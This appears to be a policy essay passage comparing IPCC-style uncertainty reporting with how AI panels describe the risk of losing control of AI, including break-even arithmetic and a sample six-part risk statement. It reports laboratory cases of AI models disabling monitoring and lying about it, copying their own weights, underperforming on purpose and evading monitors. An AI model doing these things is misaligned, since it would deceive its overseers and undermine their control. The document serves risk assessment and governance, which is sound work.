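If construction takes 30 years and the water rises by 1 centimetre a year, work must start while at least 30 centimetres of margin remain. At 2 centimetres a year, the margin must be at least 60 centimetres. Planners can measure the rate as they go, so they do not need to know today how likely a rise of 2.7 metres is.

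Sriver, Lempert and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions*, studied a simplified version of the Port of Los Angeles's decision whether to strengthen its terminals against extreme floods at their next upgrade or wait. Lempert explained in a presentation that the terminals stand high above the sea, so only the most extreme rise would threaten them, but that strengthening them between upgrades would cost much more. The team first worked out which future conditions would make early strengthening worth its cost, then asked whether those conditions were likely enough to justify it. A conventional analysis that started with full probability distributions led to similar recommendations.

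The port still had to judge whether the dangerous conditions were likely enough, which is easier than finding their exact probability but requires some idea of it. Analysts also make a judgment about probability when they list the futures against which to test a policy, since calling a future "plausible" is a weak claim about its probability. However, people who disagree about whether a future has a 2% or a 20% chance may still agree that it belongs on the list.

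AR6 drew on these methods, especially in its volume on impacts and adaptation, which reported with high confidence that they were helping people make timely decisions. Lempert and colleagues are not neutral judges, since most of them helped write AR6 and Lempert helped develop the methods, but they accept that the methods do not solve every problem. High-end values also have limits. An engineer can use them to work out how high a wall would have to be, but not whether it is worth building.

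For AI, some measures would be useful in almost any future. Protecting a powerful model against theft, for example, makes sense whether or not the model could escape human control. A plan that waits for a warning is riskier, because an AI company might have only days between the first clear sign of trouble and a loss of control, whereas the Environment Agency could rely on decades of slowly rising water.

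### A break-even example

Lempert and colleagues give an example where even a stated likelihood may be too imprecise. An "extremely unlikely" flood has a probability between 0% and 5%, but a flood manager might respond very differently to 1% than to 5%. A break-even calculation shows how the precision needed depends on the decision.

Suppose that a measure costs $1 billion and cuts the chance of a $10 trillion loss by a tenth. If the original chance is p, the measure saves on average

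0.1 × p × $10 trillion = p × $1 trillion.

Suppose a measure costs $1 billion and would prevent $1 trillion in losses if a catastrophe would otherwise occur. Its expected benefit exceeds its cost only if the probability of the catastrophe is greater than 0.1%. If the same measure cost $50 billion, the probability would have to be greater than 5%.

Now suppose that experts' estimates of p run from 0.4% to 10%. The table shows the average gain after subtracting the cost.

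| Cost of the measure | Break-even probability | Net gain if p is 0.4% | Net gain if p is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.1% | $3 billion | $99 billion |
| $50 billion | 5% | −$46 billion | $50 billion |

If the measure costs $1 billion, every expert's estimate justifies it, so the government doesn't have to decide which expert is right. The measure would be worth its cost even if the lowest estimate were three times too high. If it costs $50 billion, whether it is worthwhile depends on which experts are right, and an assessment that withholds a probability leaves out the information the government most needs. The government might then pay for research to narrow the range, or look for a cheaper measure.

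The break-even probability also depends on how well the measure works. If the $1 billion measure cut the chance of catastrophe by a hundredth instead of a tenth, it would be worth its cost only if that chance were above 1%, which is within the experts' range. For AI, a measure's effectiveness may be harder to estimate than the probability of catastrophe, because nobody has seen a safeguard prevent one. A measure that is worth its cost may also be a worse use of the money than another measure.

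People can often decide on precautions without an agreed probability of catastrophe when the burden is small compared with the possible loss. They need one for very burdensome precautions, such as a long worldwide halt to AI development.

### When the loss is human extinction

The calculation works for a loss of $10 trillion because people could survive it and rebuild. Human extinction has no obvious price. One could multiply 8 billion people by $10 million, roughly the value that American government agencies place on preventing one death, which gives $80,000 trillion. The $1 billion measure would then pay for itself if the chance of extinction were above one in 8 million, and the $50 billion measure if it were above one in 160,000.

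Few people could credibly claim to know that the risk is lower than that, so almost any measure would pass if someone claimed it cut the risk by a tenth. The calculation would no longer help a government choose between measures. The $10 million is also a poor guide because it is based on what people will pay to reduce small risks to themselves. It leaves out everyone who would never be born, and that nobody would be left to learn from the mistake or compensate the victims. It also leaves out whether a few companies should be allowed to impose such a risk on everyone else.

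The economist Martin Weitzman argued that the worst outcomes can dominate a cost-benefit analysis even if they are very improbable. This happens when a distribution has a fat tail, meaning that the probability of extreme losses falls only slowly as the losses grow. If the probability is multiplied by r each time the loss doubles, each doubling adds 2r times as much to the average loss as the one before. The average is finite if r = 0.4, because each doubling adds 0.8 times as much as the last, but it grows without limit if r = 0.6, because each adds 1.2 times as much.

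Weitzman thought scientists know too little about extreme warming to rule out a tail of this kind, especially since a given loss hurts people more the poorer they already are. The result of the analysis would then depend on the outcomes with the least evidence. According to Lempert and colleagues, he concluded in 2011 that no one could objectively estimate climate damage in advance, because by the time scientists could quantify the extremes, it would be too late to avoid them.

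The main objection, which William Nordhaus and others raised, is that the infinite result comes from assuming that losses have no upper limit, when humanity cannot lose more than everything it has. Without a limit, people would also have to spend nearly all their income on preventing any tiny risk of extinction, including from asteroids. With a limit, the total is finite but can depend heavily on the limit the economist chooses. Weitzman's argument therefore gives a good reason to distrust a precise cost-benefit result for catastrophe, but it does not show that society should spend without limit to prevent one.

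Bettis, Dietz and Silver (2016), in *The risk of climate ruin*, suggested that society should decide how large a risk of the worst case it will accept, as regulators do for insurance companies. European rules require an insurer to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. This approach avoids putting a price on extinction, but it makes the probability more important. A regulator can check an insurer against the 1-in-200 standard because the insurer has records of past claims. If a government set a similar limit for AI catastrophe, developers would have to show that their systems stayed below it, which they could not do if nobody can reliably estimate the probability.

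## Writing such a statement about loss of control of AI

Two international groups of scientists have had to describe loss of control for governments, and neither used the IPCC's likelihood phrases or confidence ratings for it.

### The wording of the International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) sets out three conditions for loss of control. AI systems would need abilities that could undermine human control and a tendency to use them that way, and people would have to deploy the systems in settings where the systems could do harm. The abilities include planning over long periods, deceiving people, evading monitoring and making copies of themselves.

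A harmful tendency can arise without anyone intending it. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. It had learned a goal that matched the researchers' goal only during training. A far more capable system with a mistaken goal might resist correction in order to keep pursuing it.

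The evidence comes mainly from laboratories. When researchers told AI models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled simulated monitoring and then made false statements about what they had done. In another test, a model copied what it had been told were its own code and weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to a new server. But models could not reliably complete other steps needed to copy themselves, such as passing identity checks to rent computers.

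In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues concluded that current AI systems showed early signs of the abilities relevant to loss of control, but not at levels that would enable it. This conclusion is more useful than a general warning because it rules out loss of control by the systems of that time. Anyone who quotes it should give the date, because AI agents broke into outside systems that summer.

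Their wording on likelihood is much vaguer. They wrote that expert opinion "varies greatly". Some experts find loss of control implausible, and others think it likely enough to deserve attention because it could be so severe. The finding includes no probability, range of estimates or confidence rating, so a reader cannot tell whether the worried experts mean a chance of 0.1% or 20%. Surveys of AI researchers could have given some idea of the spread.

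### The UN panel's preliminary report

The United Nations General Assembly set up the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. In its preliminary report, published in July, the panel (2026) warned that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods of managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Its examples were inexperienced people using AI maliciously and the lack of reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems.

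"May" is as vague about probability as "cannot be ruled out". The panel did write that the risk of losing control grows significantly as people give AI systems more freedom to act. AR6 assigned high confidence to its similar finding about warming, but the panel gave no confidence rating, so readers cannot judge how well the evidence supports its claim.

The panel also listed examples of subjects on which it could not yet draw confident conclusions, including jobs, productivity and the use of AI to make biological weapons. Loss of control is not on the list, so a reader could wrongly infer that the science on it is settled.

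Its co-chair Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, used stronger words in a press release, saying that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). On its own, this is a weak claim, since scientists can guarantee very little about any future technology. The panel itself said more narrowly that nobody can guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and that in some cases they have already failed to do so.

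People who proposed such a panel often took the IPCC as a precedent. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) called it the most famous example of the UN building scientific consensus on a global risk. But a panel can copy the IPCC's institutions without adopting its way of expressing uncertainty.

### Probabilistic risk assessment as an alternative

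Where AR6 withheld a probability, a rival approach called probabilistic risk assessment sets out to estimate one. Engineers have used it for spacecraft since the Apollo programme, and for nuclear power stations. They list the sequences of faults that could cause an accident and combine the probabilities along each sequence. With invented numbers, a calculation for a reactor might be:

yearly chance of core damage = chance of a burst pipe × chance that the cooling pump then fails × chance that the backup also fails

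= 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in a million.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version of that method for general-purpose AI. Assessors search for hazards by reviewing a system's abilities, its specialist knowledge and what it can gain access to. They then trace how each hazard could harm society, estimate its likelihood and severity, and record their evidence and assumptions. Because there are few data on rare disasters, they estimate probabilities in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of as single numbers.

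The method is harder to apply to AI than to reactors, as Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledged. Engineers have failure records for pumps, but nobody can divide a modern AI model into parts with known failure rates. The model may also get around safeguards in ways its designers did not foresee. If a system that can evade one monitor can usually evade the backup too, the last factor in the calculation is close to 1 instead of 0.01, which makes the risk about a hundred times higher.

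Multiplying the probabilities of several steps also widens the range quickly. If each of three steps has a probability between 1% and 10%, the whole sequence has a probability between one in a million and one in a thousand. Such a wide range may still help a company decide whether to release a model. The company could compare the model with an earlier one and see which step is most uncertain. Documenting a rough estimate is also better than leaving it undocumented.

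An international assessment, by contrast, covers a whole field and systems that do not yet exist, so assessors would have little basis for choosing the bands. They could still use the method to trace possible routes to harm and record their assumptions, without multiplying the probabilities of the steps to get a final one.

### An illustrative statement

Anyone writing a statement about loss of control must first decide what the term covers. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no common, clear definition in research on AI or in other safety-critical industries. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the European Union's definition, which covers people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Loss of control in this sense could occur without the model acting outside anyone's control.

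The statement below uses "loss of control" in the narrower sense used so far, which excludes a gradual loss of human influence. A gradual loss has different causes and would need its own statement. The Met Office asks scientists who call a change irreversible to name the timescale, so the statement includes the phrase "for months or longer".

This is the author's own illustration, written in October 2026. No scientific body has reviewed it.

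1. What people have observed: In laboratory tests, some AI models have disabled simulated monitoring and given false accounts of it. In 2026, AI agents entered outside computer systems without authorisation. No system is publicly known to have defeated its developers' attempts to regain control for months or longer.
2. How it could happen: Training can give a system a goal that its developers did not intend. If they tried to correct or stop the system, it might hide its actions, copy itself to other computers or block their attempts in order to keep pursuing that goal.
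3. The conditions it needs: The system would have to be able to act on its own for long periods, avoid detection and overcome attempts to stop it. It would also have to use these abilities against people's wishes. It would need access to computing power, money or important infrastructure, and the safeguards in place would have to fail.
4. The consequences if it happens: These could range from costly disruption to mass death or a permanent loss of human control. The worst outcomes would require further steps that have no precedent, such as a system taking over infrastructure that people need to survive.
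5. What is known about its likelihood: The probability by 2030 is not well known. We cannot rule it out if AI continues to improve at its recent pace, because nobody has a reliable method for controlling highly autonomous systems. Some experts consider it implausible. In a survey from December 2024, 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, and 26% gave at least 25%. Those answers concern a different outcome, so they do not give a probability of loss of control.
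6. What would change this assessment: We would be more concerned if a system kept running on computers that its developers could not reach, or if developers took longer and longer to stop agents that exceeded their limits. We would be less concerned if independent evaluators could reliably find harmful goals that researchers had deliberately hidden in test models, and then found none in the most advanced systems.

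*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends tracking evidence similar to that in the last item, such as whether AI systems can copy themselves or resist shutdown, and how often and why they do so.

The list of conditions is probably the weakest part. Bengio and colleagues note that experts disagree about which abilities loss of control would require, and at what level. The claim "We cannot rule it out" depends on a thorough search for obstacles, which a real panel would have to carry out and describe. The panel would also rate its confidence in each finding. It would probably rate the first higher than the third, but the IPCC's ratings come from a team that has weighed the evidence together, so one author should not assign them.

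### What a minister could do with it

Suppose a minister receives one of three texts: the statement above, "The probability of loss of control by 2030 is 5%", or "Loss of control cannot be ruled out".

| Task | "5%" | "Cannot be ruled out" | Six-part statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the risk to a national list of risks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weigh the cost of a precaution against its benefit | Yes, if the number is sound | No | Only by trying several probabilities |
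| Choose which safeguards to require | No | No | Yes, from the conditions |
| Decide what to monitor | No | No | Yes |
| Explain the risk in one sentence | Yes | Yes | No |

The minister could use the six-part statement to look for a condition that the government can influence. For example, a system that copied itself would need computers to run on. The minister could require companies that rent out computing power to verify their customers' identities and report unusual use. In the tests described by Bengio and colleagues, models could not reliably pass such checks, so the checks may be an obstacle worth strengthening.

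The 5% estimate is more useful for comparing loss of control with a pandemic, or for deciding whether a very expensive measure is worthwhile. But the minister would have to know where it came from. If the adviser reported 3% a year later, the minister could not tell whether safeguards had improved or the forecasters had changed their minds. The six-part statement should make the reason for a change clear, because the revision would appear in a particular finding.

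The statement's length is a disadvantage. Newspapers will shorten it, and the words they are most likely to keep are "mass death". Whoever drafts it should therefore also write the short version, such as "People could lose control of advanced AI with catastrophic results; nobody can reliably say how likely this is, but limiting what AI systems can access would make it harder for this to happen." This version gives no probability, but the minister would learn more from it than from "cannot be ruled out".

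### Physical models, past climates and decades of warming

AI researchers have no equivalent of the physical laws that constrain climate storylines, and no change of procedure would give them one. A panel could commission detailed accounts of how loss of control might unfold, but these storylines would rest mostly on expert judgement. Bengio and colleagues list the lack of such accounts among the main gaps in the evidence.

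Scientists also know that sea levels were higher in some warm periods of the distant past, so they have reason to doubt an ice-sheet model that cannot reproduce those levels. AI has no record of past catastrophes, but governments can build a record of smaller incidents. According to *The Loss of Control Playbook*, California's law includes loss of control among the critical safety incidents that developers of the most advanced models should identify and report. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that providers of high-risk systems in the European Union will also have to report serious incidents. Such records would improve the first item of the statement, but would provide much less evidence about the worst consequences.

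Decades of warming have let climate scientists compare their projections with what happened. AI researchers have no comparable record, and changing their procedures cannot give them one. They and governments can, however, agree in advance which observations would trigger which response. The UN panel worries that conclusive evidence may come too late to act on, and an agreed trigger would at least shorten the delay, because the response would not have to be debated after a warning.

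### Evidence held by developers

Climate scientists rely largely on measurements from public agencies and universities. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that AI companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mainly receive the results these companies choose to share. If a company runs 20 tests and shares only the 15 with reassuring results, a panel that reads all 15 carefully can still reach the wrong conclusion.

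Governments could largely solve this by requiring independent testing, as they do for medicines and aircraft, and by giving evaluators access to the inside of a model as well as its answers. Some methods of detecting dishonesty read a model's internal activity, so an outsider who can only send it questions cannot use them. Wider access would increase the risk that someone steals the model, and companies would object to revealing trade secrets.

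Confidential evidence also conflicts with the IPCC's traceable accounts, which let readers follow how authors reached a finding. A panel could ask named evaluators to inspect the evidence and publicly confirm what they saw. Without any new law, it could also state beside each observation who designed the test, who ran it and who decided to publish the result.

### Systems that behave differently when tested

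Some AI models can recognise a test and behave differently in it, whereas an ice sheet melts at the same rate whether or not a satellite is measuring it. In experiments, models have scored lower on tests of their abilities after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions.

A large number of tests can look more reassuring than it is when the model recognises some of them as tests. If an event never occurs in n independent trials, we can be about 95% confident that its rate is below 3 ÷ n. After 1,000 tests without a harmful act, the limit would be 0.3%. But suppose the model recognised 800 of them and would have behaved well in those anyway. Then only 200 were informative, and the limit is 3 ÷ 200 = 1.5%, five times as high. Evaluators usually don't know how many tests the model recognised, so they cannot correct the figure this way. If it recognised all of them, they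 have learned nothing about how it behaves outside tests.

Better procedures can only partly solve this problem. Evaluators can make tests more realistic, examine a model's internal activity and monitor it after release. But monitoring after release finds a problem only once the system can do real harm, and developers cannot monitor a model that people have downloaded and run on their own computers. Bengio and colleagues also report that when researchers penalised evasive behaviour, models could learn to produce outputs that escaped monitoring. Assessors should therefore state whether an observation comes from a test or from ordinary use, and treat good behaviour in tests as weaker evidence than bad behaviour.

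### Change within months

Five years after AR6's volume on the physical science, its successor was still a first draft. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. If the trend continued, task length would grow between two reports by a factor of

2^(months between reports ÷ months per doubling).

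| Time between reports | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
| 1 year | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| 5 years | 380 times | 33,000 times |

Such a trend can't be relied on to hold for five years, and even an annual report could soon be out of date. According to the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, the panel will publish shorter briefs on fast-moving subjects before its next annual report, which is to inform a UN meeting in May 2027. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended reports from working groups every six months.

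A faster procedure can therefore solve much of this problem, though it allows less review. No team could answer as many comments every six months as AR6 received, but an AI panel would not need to review the whole statement that often. The observations may change within weeks, while the account of how people could lose control may stay much the same for years. A small team could update the observations every few months and leave the rest to a full annual review, unless one of the listed warning signs appeared first.

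### Authors and governments

Member governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, but the members of the UN's AI panel serve in a personal capacity and had full discretion over their report. According to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, they serve three-year terms and are independent of any government, institution or company.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains that too much government involvement can damage scientific credibility, while too little can make the findings irrelevant to policymakers. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed a compromise in which an advisory council could change the wording by a two-thirds majority and add footnotes recording dissent. Such footnotes would suit a statement about loss of control because experts disagree so much about it.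 But under any voting rule, a statement adopted over the objections of the US and Chinese governments might have little effect on those countries' companies, which develop almost all the leading general-purpose models.

The scientists must also agree among themselves. The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) quotes the panel's other co-chair, Maria Ressa, as saying that the panel included findings only if they had broad scientific consensus. This rule guards against exaggeration, but a panel that applied it to the probability of catastrophe could leave the subject out. Members who put the probability at 0.1% and members who put it at 30% could still agree on what people have observed, what conditions loss of control would require and how widely experts' estimates differ.

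Governments should also be careful about treating the two international assessments as independent confirmation of each other. Bengio has a leading role in both, and the UN panel cites the *International AI Safety Report* for several of its claims about risk. A panel's agreement with earlier work would be more informative if some members who did not write that work assessed the original evidence themselves.
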